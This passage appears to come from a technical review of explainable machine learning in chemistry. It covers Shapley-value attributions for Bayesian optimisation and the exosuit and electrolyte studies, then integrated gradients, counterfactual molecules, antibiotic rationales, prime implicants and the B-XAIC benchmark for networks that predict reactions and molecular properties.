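A counterfactual explanation is more useful here. The software would have chosen A if κ had been below about 1.67, or if B's standard deviation had been below 13 points. B's selection therefore depends partly on the value someone entered for κ, perhaps before the campaign began, and studying the chemistry alone would not reveal that.

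Expected improvement, the acquisition function in the phosphate example, has a more complicated formula:

EI(x) = (μ(x) − y\*) Φ(z) + σ(x) p(z), with z = (μ(x) − y\*) / σ(x)

Here y\* is the best yield so far, Φ(z) is the probability that the new experiment beats it, and p(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. If the best yield so far is 70 per cent, A scores 1.20 points and B scores 0.64, so the software runs A. If the best is 75 per cent, A scores 0.06 and B scores 0.30, so it runs B. The predictions for A and B are the same in both cases, so to explain a switch from A to B, a chemist might have to look at the third experiment that set the new record.

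### Dividing the score among the inputs

*Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration* (Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues, 2024) introduced ShapleyBO, a method that applies Shapley values to the acquisition function. It uses the Shapley formula given earlier, but divides the candidate's score instead of its predicted yield.

The calculation starts after the software has selected B. ShapleyBO fixes B's solvent, varies the temperature across the search space and averages the resulting scores. It then fixes B's temperature and varies the solvent. It compares these averages with the average score for the whole search space to calculate each input's share. With more inputs, it estimates the shares by random sampling.

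The useful step comes next. Shapley values are linear, which means that an input's share of a sum equals the sum of its shares of the parts. For the upper confidence bound this gives

φ_i(UCB) = φ_i(μ) + κφ_i(σ)

ShapleyBO can therefore calculate how much each input contributes to the predicted yield and to the standard deviation, multiply the standard deviation contribution by κ, and add the two. Suppose the average predicted yield across the search space is 45 per cent and the average standard deviation is 10 points. With κ at 2, the average score is 65, which leaves 15 points of B's score to explain.

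| | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Score (κ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-space average | 45 | 10 | 65 |
| Solvent | +8 | +1 | +10 |
| Temperature | −3 | +4 | +5 |
| Candidate B | 50 | 15 | 80 |

The solvent's share comes mostly from a higher predicted yield. The temperature lowers the predicted yield by 3 points but adds 4 points of standard deviation, which are worth 8 points of score, so its share of 5 comes entirely from uncertainty. A chemist who knows that the product decomposes at B's temperature now has good grounds to object, because that temperature raised the score only through a lack of data.

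Rodemann and colleagues first checked the method on mathematical functions where they knew what the shares should look like. In one function of four inputs, each input had more influence than the one before, and the average shares over 30 searches rose in the same order. When the weight on uncertainty was high, uncertainty mattered most early in the search and predicted value mattered more later. When the weight was low, the chosen points were often less uncertain than average, so uncertainty counted against them but was outweighed by their good predicted values.

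The same linearity allows a third component, a penalty for scatter between repeats of the same experiment. More data reduces some kinds of uncertainty but not this scatter, and researchers may want the software to avoid conditions that give erratic results. Rodemann and colleagues tested a score with this penalty on a function of two inputs, where the scatter depended mainly on the first. ShapleyBO assigned nearly all the avoidance of scatter to the first input and most of the improvement in predicted value to the second. A laboratory would normally need repeat runs to estimate the scatter well enough to use this component.

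Expected improvement is harder to divide between predicted yield and standard deviation. Its Shapley values still add up to the right total, but the formula is not a sum of the two with fixed weights. Under the upper confidence bound, an extra point of predicted yield always raises the score by 1 point, and an extra point of standard deviation always raises it by κ. Under expected improvement, with a best yield of 72 per cent, an extra point of predicted yield raises the score by about 0.25 for A and 0.07 for B. An extra point of standard deviation raises it by 0.32 for A and 0.14 for B.

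The standard deviation affects both terms of the formula because it also appears inside z. If B's standard deviation fell from 15 to 3, both terms would shrink almost to zero, the first from −1.57 and the second from 2.04. The terms therefore don't separate expected value from uncertainty, so linearity can't be used to give each input a share of both. Researchers could still choose a convention for dividing the score, but the answer would depend partly on the convention.

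### Compared with what?

The chemist wanted to know why the software preferred B to A. The table for B shows only why B scores higher than an average point in the search space, most of which nobody would consider running.

A more direct answer starts from A and changes its solvent and temperature to B's, one at a time. Suppose A with B's solvent has a predicted yield of 68 per cent and a standard deviation of 4, so it scores 76. A with B's temperature has a predicted yield of 54 per cent and a standard deviation of 12, so it scores 78. Changing the solvent adds nothing if it comes first and 2 points if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1. Changing the temperature adds 2 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 3. The two values add up to the 4-point difference between A and B.

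The order of importance reverses when B is compared with A instead of the search-space average. The solvent accounts for 10 of B's 15 extra points over the average, while the temperature accounts for 3 of its 4 extra points over A. Both calculations are correct and describe the same surrogate. The solvent explains little of the difference between A and B because both have good solvents.

In *HyperSHAP*, Wever, Muschalik and colleagues use this kind of comparison to explain the tuning of machine-learning models, usually starting from a default configuration. They warn that the choice of starting point strongly influences the explanation. For a laboratory, the best starting point is usually the runner-up, which the software has already scored. A chemist may also want to compare the proposed experiment with a particular alternative, such as one using the group's usual conditions.

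### Testing ShapleyBO on simulated exosuit users

The main evidence that ShapleyBO helps anyone make better decisions comes from wearable robotics, not chemistry. The device, a soft exosuit that supports the back, has one setting for how much it helps the wearer lift something and another for how much it helps lower it. In an earlier experiment, 15 healthy people compared pairs of setting combinations while lifting a 2-kilogram load and reported which of each pair they preferred. Rodemann and colleagues used these answers to build a mathematical function for each person that gave a preference score to any combination of settings.

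The people took no further part. A second Bayesian optimiser simulated the human user, with 90 data points of prior knowledge against 3 for the optimiser it supervised. Rodemann and colleagues compared five arrangements: the optimiser alone, the simulated human alone, and three teams in which the simulated human could replace a proposal. In the first team, it intervened at regular intervals. In the second, it decided whether to intervene based on the proposed settings, and in the third, based on their Shapley values. There, it accepted a proposal if the ratio between the two settings' Shapley values was within a factor of two of the ratio typical of its own choices.

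Across 40 simulated rounds of 10 trials each, the team with Shapley values did best on average for all 15 preference functions, and its advantage was statistically significant for 10 of them.

The simulated human followed a fixed numerical rule, so the study could not show whether a person would understand the Shapley values or act on them sensibly. The result also depended on the simulated human's large head start in knowledge. When Rodemann and colleagues cut it drastically, all three teams did worse than the optimiser alone. The optimiser put a weight of 20 on uncertainty, which is a lot of exploration for only 10 trials, although varying the weight reportedly did not change the results much.

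Another limitation is that the rule for intervening used only the Shapley values for the *predicted* preference. The shares due to uncertainty, which distinguish ShapleyBO from an ordinary attribution of the prediction, were not used to accept or reject proposals. The study therefore provides some evidence that attributions can help a well-informed supervisor, but little evidence that explaining the selection helps more than explaining the prediction. *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration For Exosuit Personalization*, a later version of the work by Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues, leaves a study with real users to future research. It also leaves open how stable the Shapley values are when the random seed, the noise or the kernel changes.

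### Rules for what to adjust

Some users of Bayesian optimisation never see the search. They receive the recommended settings at the end and adjust them by hand, as engineers do when calibrating an engine. Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert (2024) designed TNTRules ("Tune-No-Tune Rules") for this situation in *Explainable Bayesian Optimization*.

TNTRules first samples new points evenly from the whole search space, because the points from the campaign are few and clustered around the good regions. The surrogate gives a predicted value and standard deviation for each new point. The method then groups similar points, splits any group whose predictions vary too much, and turns each group into a rule. A rule for a reaction might be that a temperature of 70–90 °C with 1.5–2 equivalents of base should give a yield between 60 and 78 per cent. Finally, the method ranks the rules, discards the less useful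 ones, and tests how sensitive the surrogate is to each input within a rule. The user gets advice such as "leave the base alone and adjust the temperature between 70 and 90 °C".

TNTRules is helpful to someone working near a known optimum, but it does not explain why the software chose the next experiment, because it does not use the acquisition function that scores the candidates. If the software ran experiment B instead of A, TNTRules could show that B lies in a poorly understood region, but not that this uncertainty raised B's score above A's.

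Chakraborty and colleagues tested the rules on five standard mathematical functions and on tuning neural networks with public data sets. They did no physical experiments. They measured correctness by how often the surrogate's prediction, for points inside a rule's input ranges, fell within the rule's predicted range. TNTRules scored 98 or 99 per cent on the mathematical functions, using one to four rules for each, and between 81 and 100 per cent on six neural-network tasks. It generally beat the three methods they compared it with, though on one task an ordinary set of 977 decision rules scored 84 per cent, against 81 per cent for TNTRules with 5 rules.

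These figures mostly measure how closely the rules match the surrogate. They also make the rules look somewhat better than they are, because each rule's predicted range extends two standard deviations beyond the surrogate's predictions. Where the surrogate is uncertain, the range is wide, so the rule is easier to satisfy and less informative.

Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) later tested the rules with 213 online participants in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*. Participants operated a virtual egg cooker, whose six settings included the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude, and a formula calculated the cooking time. In each of six tasks, they received the optimiser's recommended settings and had up to five attempts to adjust them to produce a soft-boiled egg. Each group worked with the recommendation alone, as a baseline, and also with advice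 from TNTRules, which was a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text, depending on the group.

All three kinds of explanation led to more successes in fewer attempts, and participants reported better understanding and more confidence without a heavier workload. The format made no clear difference. But the explanations specified which settings to change and over what range, which the recommendation alone did not. People may have done better because they had these directions, whether or not they understood why the optimiser had made its recommendation. Every explanation gave the same advice, which came from a surrogate of a simple formula, so the experiment did not test what happens when a convincing explanation is wrong.

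### Showing the chemist two candidates

*Looping in the Human* (Adachi, Planden and colleagues, 2023) describes CoExBO, a method that bears more directly on the choice between two experiments because it shows an expert two candidates and lets the expert decide. Before the search starts, the expert looks at 100 random pairs of conditions and says which of each pair seems more promising. The software fits a model of the expert's preferences to these answers. In each round, it proposes the candidate with the highest upper confidence bound and a second candidate whose score also takes the preference model into account.

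For both candidates, the expert sees Shapley values for the score, the predicted value and the standard deviation, and maps of the surrogate's predictions for the two most important inputs. The expert picks one candidate, the experiment goes ahead, and the software reports the probability that the expert picked the better one. The preference model loses influence as data accumulate, so the search eventually approaches ordinary Bayesian optimisation even if the expert's preferences are bad. Bad preferences could still slow down a short campaign.

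Adachi and colleagues tested CoExBO with four battery researchers on two problems in electrolyte design. An electrolyte is the liquid through which ions move inside a battery, and the aim was to find the mixture that conducted them best. The researchers could vary the concentration of a lithium salt and the proportions of three solvents. One mixture was well known and the other was unfamiliar to all four. The experiments were simulated. The software calculated each conductivity from a function fitted to published measurements and added random noise.

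In both problems, the experts found good mixtures faster with the explanations than without them, and more often picked the better of the two candidates. CoExBO with explanations also outperformed the eight other approaches it was compared with. This study is more relevant than the exosuit study because real specialists made the decisions. However, four people is a very small sample, and a fitted function doesn't include problems that a chemist might notice in a laboratory, such as contaminated solvents or faulty electrodes.

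Participants also differed in ways the averages don't show. One relied heavily on the optimiser's suggestions at first, and another kept trusting their own preferences even as the surrogate improved. Adachi and colleagues observed that participants tended to expect the surrogate and its explanations to give an "oracle" understanding of the whole process, which a model with so little data cannot provide.

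They describe one pair in which the optimiser's own candidate had the higher score, but the Shapley values for the other candidate gave more weight to the lithium salt, as chemical expertise would suggest. An expert might reasonably prefer the second candidate for that reason. Agreement with expertise makes an explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that the candidate will conduct better. An expert's preference could be most misleading when the surrogate has captured a pattern that the expert doesn't know.

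The displayed Shapley values also differ slightly from the shares of the score that selected the candidate. To save computation, Adachi and colleagues averaged the variance and then took its square root, instead of averaging the standard deviation. This gives an upper bound on the average score, so the attribution is an approximation even for a scoring formula that separates cleanly.

When an expert makes the final choice between two candidates, the acquisition function explains only how those two were selected. Explaining why the laboratory ran one of them also requires the expert's reason, but CoExBO records only which one the expert picked. The expert's contribution may matter most at the beginning. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) cites a study by Kanarik and colleagues in which expert knowledge sped up the early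 search, while the algorithm alone was more efficient later.

### Choices with little reason to find

Some experiments are chosen for reasons unrelated to chemistry, most clearly the first ones in a campaign. A surrogate needs data before it can predict anything, so the software often starts with random conditions or with a sequence that spreads points evenly through the search space. Adachi and colleagues began each search with ten points from such a sequence. A chemist could explain that the whole set covers the space, but each point is there only because the sequence generated it. An attribution calculated later, with a surrogate fitted to the results, would still list reasons for a point, even though they played no part in choosing it.

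Chance can also enter later. Software often searches for the highest acquisition score by starting from several random points and moving toward higher scores from each, so a different random seed may lead it to a different peak. In *Thompson sampling*, the selection rule itself is random. The software draws a random curve from those compatible with the data under the Gaussian process, then chooses the experiment where that curve is highest. If A and B were the only candidates and their predictions were independent, Thompson sampling would choose B about one time in ten. The two predictions and their uncertainties would explain that probability, but nothing more would explain why a particular draw favored B.

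Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe how Hong and colleagues used Thompson sampling to search 720 battery electrolytes, with a surrogate model that had a neural network as part of its kernel. After three rounds, the average lifetime of the test cells had increased about threefold. Randomness can help by stopping a search from returning to the same region, and Adachi and colleagues cite work in which varying κ at random made the search faster. But a chemist who doesn't realise that a choice came from this randomness may look for a chemical reason that doesn't exist.

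If the software stores the random seed along with the data and settings, researchers can reproduce the choice exactly. They can also repeat the selection step on the same data with, say, twenty different seeds. If the proposed experiment ranks first every time, its score is worth explaining, but if it ranks first only twice, explaining its merits would overstate how firmly the data support it.

Near-ties cause a similar problem without any randomness. With a best yield so far of 72 per cent, expected improvement gives A a score of 0.45 and B a score of 0.47. A small change to the length scales or to one measured yield could reverse the order, and the software would then run A even though the case for B was almost as strong as before. When scores are this close, a list of the top few candidates with their scores is more informative than a detailed attribution for the winner.

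In the battery tests, the two candidates became more alike as the search went on. Experts without explanations became erratic in choosing the better one, while those with explanations stayed accurate. So Shapley values can help people see small differences, but these may not be worth much effort to explain when the two mixtures are similar.

A laboratory that runs a batch of 96 small reactions on one plate has to choose them all before it sees any results. If the software took the 96 highest scores, many of the reactions might be nearly identical. A common remedy is to choose the experiments one at a time. After picking B, the software temporarily adds B's predicted yield of 50 per cent to the data, as if it had been measured. This leaves the predicted yields unchanged but reduces the uncertainty near B. The software then scores the remaining candidates again.

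Suppose a third candidate, C, is very similar to B, with a predicted yield of 49 per cent and a standard deviation of 15. It scores 79 at first, ahead of A at 76. Once B is in the batch, C's standard deviation falls to 5 and its score to 59, so A takes the second place. A chemist relying on an attribution based on the original scores would wrongly conclude that C should have come second. To explain why A was chosen, the chemist needs to know that the software picked B first and that this lowered C's score.

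## Explaining neural networks that read molecules and reactions

The surrogates in the previous sections took inputs a chemist would recognise, such as temperature or solvent. Many networks that recommend conditions or predict products take in whole molecules instead. They first turn each molecule into hundreds of numbers, and nobody decides in advance what those numbers should mean. An explanation that is useful to a chemist has to trace the numbers back to atoms, groups of atoms, or reactions in the training data.

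### From a molecule to unnamed numbers

A network can read a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as the lines between them. Each atom starts with a list of numbers that records facts such as its element and how many hydrogens are bonded to it. In several rounds of *message passing*, the network updates each atom's list using the lists of its neighbours. After three rounds, the numbers stored at a carbon atom can depend on an oxygen three bonds away. The network then combines all the atoms' lists and calculates its prediction from the result.

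A network can also read a molecule as text, usually in a notation called SMILES. Acetic acid is written as CC(=O)O, where the letters are atoms, the equals sign is a double bond, the brackets mark a branch, and the hydrogens are left out. The network splits the text into short pieces called tokens and converts each token into a list of numbers. Acetic acid can also be written as OC(C)=O, and the network has to learn that the two strings represent the same molecule.

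Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the data. It doesn't reward the network for keeping "carbonyl group" in one place, so a concept can be spread over many numbers, and a single number can respond to several unrelated concepts. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) calls this problem polysemanticity and tries to untangle the concepts with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the first network's internal numbers from a few active features at a time. In one common version,

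z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where x is the original list of numbers, TopK keeps the k largest features and sets the rest to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The hope is that each feature in z will respond to one thing that a chemist can name.

*Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to SMI-TED, a model that summarises any molecule in 768 numbers. As a safeguard, the researchers chose an autoencoder whose reconstructions could still be decoded into the original molecules. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) compares each feature's activity with a library of chemical patterns to see whether the feature tracks a kind of atom, an atom in a particular setting, or a whole substructure. A feature could match a pattern by luck, or the model's raw numbers might match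 it just as well. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) therefore includes a controlled comparison of how well autoencoder features and raw model directions detect ten functional groups in 10,000 molecules.

A feature that responds to every carbonyl group and nothing else shows that the network has this information, but the network might not use it for the prediction in question. To find out, researchers would have to switch the feature off and see whether the prediction changed. Most methods chemists use skip the network's internal numbers and connect the prediction directly to the input.

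### Dividing a prediction among atoms

The usual way to do this is with gradients. A gradient is a slope that measures how much the prediction would change if one input number rose slightly. The obvious approach, measuring the slopes for the molecule itself, can fail badly.

Suppose a network detects chlorine, and a molecule has two chlorine atoms. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if the corresponding atom is present and 0 if it is absent, and let the output be F = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂). Either atom alone is enough to make the output 1. When both are present, slightly changing x₁ or x₂ alone doesn't change the output, so the slope of F with respect to each is zero and, judging by the slopes, neither atom appears to matter.

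*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids this by starting from an uninformative input, the baseline, and measuring the slopes all the way to the real molecule:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

Here x is the molecule, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the molecule. In practice the software might take 50 steps along this line and measure the slope for each input number at each step. For each number, it multiplies the average slope by the total change in that number, then adds up the results for the numbers that describe each atom. In the example, the slope for each chlorine is 1 − α, which averages 0.5, so each chlorine gets 0.5. The two shares add up to 1, the difference between the outputs for the molecule and the baseline.

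Shapley values would give the same answer here, but computing them exactly for a molecule with 30 atoms means evaluating about a billion subsets of atoms, while integrated gradients needs only the 50 steps. The drawback is that the intermediate steps use inputs that aren't molecules. Halfway along, the input contains half of each atom, which never appeared in the training data.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

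*Quantitative interpretation explains machine learning models for chemical reaction prediction* (Kovács, McCorkindale and Lee, 2021) applied the method to the Molecular Transformer, then the leading model for predicting reaction products. The model translates the SMILES text of the starting materials and reagents into the SMILES text of the product. On reactions extracted from US patents, its first choice was correct about 90 per cent of the time.

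They had to adapt the method to text. They used a row of full stops as the baseline, because a full stop in SMILES only separates one molecule from the next. Explaining a single product was uninformative, since every token matters and a missing carbon anywhere would make the answer wrong. So they chose reactions with two plausible products and attributed the difference between the two probabilities to the tokens. Attributions to a bracket or a ring number mean nothing to a chemist, so they added these to the attribution for the branch or ring they belonged to. They counted a group as important if its share of the difference was well above what an even split across all the tokens would give it.

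One test was an epoxidation, which adds an oxygen atom across a carbon–carbon double bond. The reagent prefers the double bond with more carbon groups attached, because that bond is richer in electrons. The model narrowly favored the correct product, giving it a probability of 0.43, which was 0.025 higher than the other product's. The two methyl groups responsible for the preference received large positive attributions, while the attributions elsewhere were hard to interpret. The model also predicted two other epoxidations correctly, one with a reagent that appears only 14 times in the training data. Kovács and colleagues concluded that the model was right for the right reason. The two additional correct predictions are fairly weak support for that conclusion, since a shortcut could also have produced them.

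The evidence is much stronger in the case where the model made a correct prediction for the wrong reason. A Friedel–Crafts acylation attaches an acyl group (a carbon with a double bond to oxygen) to a benzene ring. If the ring already carries another group, that group largely determines where the new one attaches. Some groups direct it to the opposite side of the ring, called the *para* position, and others to the *meta* position, two carbons away from the existing group. Fluorine directs to para, and the model correctly predicted the para product for a ring carrying fluorine. But the fluorine received very little attribution, much less than the reagent.

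That result could have meant that the model was not using the fluorine, or that the attribution was wrong. Kovács and colleagues determined which by replacing the fluorine with meta-directing groups, and the model kept predicting para. In one example, an amide group received a negative attribution, meaning that it correctly favoured the meta product, but the model still predicted para.

The training data contained far more para reactions than meta ones, so a model that always answered "para" would have been right on 98 per cent of them. To check that the imbalance was the cause, Kovács and colleagues generated artificial training sets with different proportions and tested the resulting models on 177 reactions of each kind. With equal numbers in training, the model learned the distinction and soon predicted para and meta equally often. With nine para reactions for each meta one, it favoured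 para, though longer training reduced this bias. With a hundred to one, close to the ratio in the patents, it never learned to predict meta.

### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Attributing a prediction to atoms does not help much when the prediction makes no chemical sense. For a Diels–Alder reaction, which joins two molecules into a six-membered ring, the model predicted an obviously wrong product and assigned zero probability to the real candidates. Kovács and colleagues wanted to know what the model had learned from.

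They first passed every training reaction through the part of the network that reads the input, which produces 256 numbers for each token. Averaging over the tokens gave one list of 256 numbers, u or v, for each reaction. They then scored the similarity of the new reaction u to each training reaction v as

score(u, v) = 1 / (1 + ‖u − v‖)

where ‖u − v‖ is the distance between the two lists. For the Diels–Alder example, the closest match was an erroneous entry in the database, and the next two were reactions that make carbon–carbon bonds by a different route. A separate search found only seven reactions of the Diels–Alder type in the entire database. The model had hardly seen the reaction, and that probably explains the mistake.

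This list explains a prediction less directly than the weighted list of past runs behind a Gaussian process. It shows only which reactions the network represents in a similar way, and a similar reaction may not have influenced the prediction much. To measure its influence, researchers would have to remove the reaction and retrain the network, which takes a lot of computation for a model with hundreds of thousands of training reactions. The list is still useful to a chemist because it leads to patents that describe the reactions' conditions and scale. HiRes, the recommender described earlier, also retrieves similar past reactions, but it uses them to make the prediction.

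Comparing training and test reactions also revealed a wider problem. Chemists often make long series of compounds around one core structure, so a random split puts very similar compounds in both the training and test sets. Kovács and colleagues scored the similarity of two products from 0 to 1 by the share of structural features they have in common. When they split the database in half at random, 78 per cent of the test reactions had a product that scored above 0.5 against at least one product in the training half.

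They then moved such reactions out of the test set and trained the models again.

| Reactions in the test set | Molecular Transformer | Graph-based model (WLDN5) |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| No product more than 0.6 similar to a training product | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| No product more than 0.4 similar to a training product | 74.6% | 69.3% |

Both models lose about 16 percentage points, so the problem comes from the data rather than the use of text. Random descriptors revealed the same weakness in the Buchwald–Hartwig forests.

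Kovács and colleagues proposed their stricter split as a new standard and suggested that models with explicit reaction mechanisms might be less vulnerable to bias. *Mechanism-Aware Deep Learning for Polar Reaction Prediction* (2025) takes up that approach, but still lists poor interpretability as a significant drawback of machine-learning methods compared with quantum chemistry. The patent database remains in use and supplied the reactions for the work on prime implicants described below.

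### Changing the molecule

Replacing fluorine with other groups is similar to searching for a *counterfactual molecule*, the most similar molecule that would have received a different prediction. The software makes small edits to the original molecule, such as swapping one atom or group for another. It discards edits that break the rules of bonding, runs the network on the remaining molecules, and keeps those with a different prediction. It then reports the one closest to the original, measured by the number of edits or by structural similarity.

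Replacements that should have changed the Molecular Transformer's prediction didn't, which was the evidence against the model. If replacing fluorine with a nitro group had changed the prediction from para to meta, a chemist would have had a clear answer to why the model predicted para.

Unlike integrated gradients, a counterfactual gives the chemist a complete molecule to test. If it can be made, the chemist can run the reaction and see whether the real outcome changes along with the prediction. But several equally close counterfactuals may suggest different reasons for the prediction. Some edits also produce molecules unlike any in the training data, and the prediction may then change more because the molecule is unfamiliar than because a particular group was replaced. In the chlorine example, removing either atom alone doesn't change the prediction, so a search limited to single edits would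 find no explanation.

In *B-XAIC Dataset*, Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) applied a crude version of this idea on a large scale. They trained networks to detect simple patterns in molecules, replaced the atoms of each pattern with carbon, and checked whether the networks still reported it. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed patterns and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect detector. After the replacement, the score fell from 99.8 to 0 for boron and from 99.3 to 8.6 for indole, a double ring common in natural products. It fell less, from 94.0 to 39.6, for PAINS, a list of 480 patterns known to cause false positives in drug screening. The PAINS network often gave the same answer after the replacement, so it may have been using other parts of the molecule as well.

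### Searching for a sufficient substructure

A counterfactual shows which change would have altered the prediction. A chemist can also ask how much of the molecule could be removed without altering the prediction. The best-known use of this idea is a search for antibiotics led by Felix Wong in James Collins's laboratory at MIT, published online in Nature in December 2023.

The 2026 review *Antibacterial Drug Discovery* describes how a network trained on measurements of *E. coli* growth had already led researchers to halicin, an antibiotic that works against several drug-resistant bacteria. But such a network only ranks compounds. Wong and colleagues suspected that a few substructures accounted for most of its high scores, and that finding them would lead to whole classes of antibiotics.

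They first measured how 39,312 compounds affected bacteria and human cells, according to *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research*, another 2026 review. They trained groups of graph networks on the results and used them to predict the activity and toxicity of 12,076,365 more compounds. In compounds with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity, they then looked for a *rationale*, a connected piece of the molecule that the network would still score highly on its own.

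They did this with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to choose moves. Here each move removes a ring or bond from the edge of the molecule. The software uses the network to score what remains, explores more of the sequences that keep the score high, and stops when the piece is small enough. Compounds that share a rationale form a possible structural class.

Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds in the laboratory, and the active ones were more common in the classes that the rationales defined. One class worked against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria, including MRSA, and reduced MRSA infections in mice. So the rationales helped the researchers choose what to test. They also gave chemists a structure common to a class of compounds to build on, which a single high-scoring compound does not provide.

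The explanation of how the compounds kill bacteria came from laboratory evidence, not from the rationales. Wong told MIT News that the compounds attack bacterial membranes by disrupting the "proton motive force", the difference in charge and acidity that bacteria use for energy. The network was trained on structures and measured activity, so it has no representation of a membrane.

A rationale also explains the network less well than it seems to, because a piece cut out of a molecule is a different molecule. *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes one way this causes errors. When software breaks a bond, it fills the gap with hydrogen, which can make the cut end look like a chemical group that wasn't in the original molecule. A high score for the isolated piece therefore doesn't guarantee that the piece produced the high score in the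 whole molecule.

At the time of publication, the researchers planned further work on the compounds through Phare Bio, a non-profit that Collins co-founded, and Collins's laboratory was designing new candidates based on the results. *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research* presents the study as proof that models for drug discovery can be interpretable. It also describes a later network, MFAGCN, which combines molecular graphs with three kinds of structural checklist and helps to identify functional groups that affect antibacterial activity. "Proof" is too strong for the rationales, because the laboratory tests showed that they were useful, and a rationale can help chemists decide where to look even if it describes the network imperfectly.

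### Prime implicants and their guarantee

Weinbauer, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Prime Implicant Explanations for Reaction Feasibility Prediction*, tried to replace the approximate search with an exact one. Their network classifies a proposed reaction as feasible or infeasible. Its input is a single graph that combines the starting materials and products and labels every bond with its state before and after the reaction. The bonds that change make up the *reaction centre*.

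The explanation is a part Z of the full reaction graph G. It has to be connected and contain the reaction centre, and it must satisfy

h(Z′) = h(G) for every Z′ with Z ⊆ Z′ ⊆ G

where h is the network's verdict and Z′ is any connected graph between Z and G. In other words, the verdict stays the same however much of the remaining molecule is put back. Z must also be minimal, so that no smaller part has this property. Logicians call a minimal sufficient condition of this kind a *prime implicant*. An antibiotic rationale has to score highly only by itself, while a prime implicant has to keep the verdict at every stage on the way back to the complete reaction.

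To find an explanation, the software starts with the whole reaction and removes one bond at a time, running the network again after each removal. If the prediction changes, the software discards that piece and every smaller piece that would have come from it. The smallest remaining pieces are the explanations.

The search is exhaustive, so the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of bonds. A reaction graph with 24 bonds, two of them in the reaction centre, has up to 2²² (about four million) possible parts. With 50 bonds, the limit is about 280 trillion. Each part must be connected, which reduces these numbers, but they still grow exponentially. Weinbauer and colleagues restricted their tests to reactions with at most 25 atoms, not counting hydrogen. Some useful reactions are that small, but many drug syntheses involve larger ones.

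They tested the method on one type of reaction, in which a nitrogen replaces an oxygen attached to a carbon. They trained and tested the network on 7,618 reactions, half of them feasible, and it was about 86 per cent accurate. For 179 reactions that the network had correctly classified as feasible, they compared its prime implicants with the atoms and bonds that a chemist would consider essential. For instance, making an amide from an ester depends on the double bond between carbon and oxygen next to the reaction centre, so a good explanation has to include that bond.

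Most explanations contained the essential parts but also many unnecessary atoms. On a scale from 1 (an exact match) to 6 (essential parts missing), only 3 per cent received a 1 or 2, and 70 per cent received a 5 (essential parts present among too many other atoms) or 6. Lowering the probability required to classify a reaction as feasible from 50 to 20 per cent raised the share receiving a 1 or 2 to 16 per cent and reduced the share receiving a 5 or 6 to 54 per cent. The lower threshold helped because a single doubtful "infeasible" classification anywhere in the search rules out all the smaller pieces below it.

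The method's guarantee concerns the network rather than the chemistry, so the surplus atoms are not errors in the method. If a prime implicant contains five carbon atoms that play no part in the reaction, the network's prediction becomes unreliable when they are removed, possibly because the trimmed molecules are unlike its training data. Weinbauer and colleagues also point out that some of the trimmed reactions may be infeasible. In those cases, the changed prediction is correct and the explanation has to include the extra atoms.

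The guarantee is also narrower than "these atoms are enough" suggests, because it covers putting back atoms of the original molecule but not attaching different ones. A reaction rarely has just one prime implicant. With the lower threshold, the median was 33 per reaction, and one reaction had 823. All of them are correct, so a chemist still has to decide which to look at.

### Scoring explanations against a known answer

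In all these studies, researchers judged an explanation partly by whether it made chemical sense, which tests plausibility. To test faithfulness, they need to know what the network actually used, and ordinary data can't show this. *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (2025) notes that real data sets label whole molecules without identifying the atoms responsible.

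Proszewska and colleagues therefore built their benchmark, B-XAIC, from tasks where the answer follows from a rule. It contains 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks, including finding boron, phosphorus, halogens or indole, and counting rings. If the task is to find boron, the explanation should highlight the boron atom, or no atom if the molecule contains no boron.

The table gives average scores for some of the methods on the most accurate network. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen relevant atom ranks above an irrelevant one, so guessing would score 0.5. Among molecules without the pattern, the other score is the share in which the method highlighted nothing.

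| Method | Ranking of relevant atoms | Nothing highlighted when the pattern is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Deconvolution | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.68 |

No method does well both at finding a pattern when it is present and at selecting no atoms when it is absent. Integrated gradients is good at finding the pattern, but it still selects some atoms in most molecules that lack it. SubgraphX, which looks for influential substructures, seldom makes this mistake but is worse at finding the right atoms. These tasks are very easy by the standards of chemistry, and the network solved most of them almost perfectly.

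The methods can also give different results for the same molecule, even when they work in similar ways. One may give every atom a value near zero where another gives every atom about 4.5, so no single threshold for "important" works for all of them. A method's results can also depend on whether it scores atoms or bonds. Deconvolution highlighted no atoms in 79 per cent of the molecules without the pattern, but when it scored bonds instead, it highlighted none in only 38 per cent.

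A low score could still result from the network solving the task by some means other than the rule. Proszewska and colleagues made this less likely with the carbon replacements, and by showing that the networks could still detect several of the patterns in random assemblies of atoms, but they acknowledge that they could not rule it out entirely.

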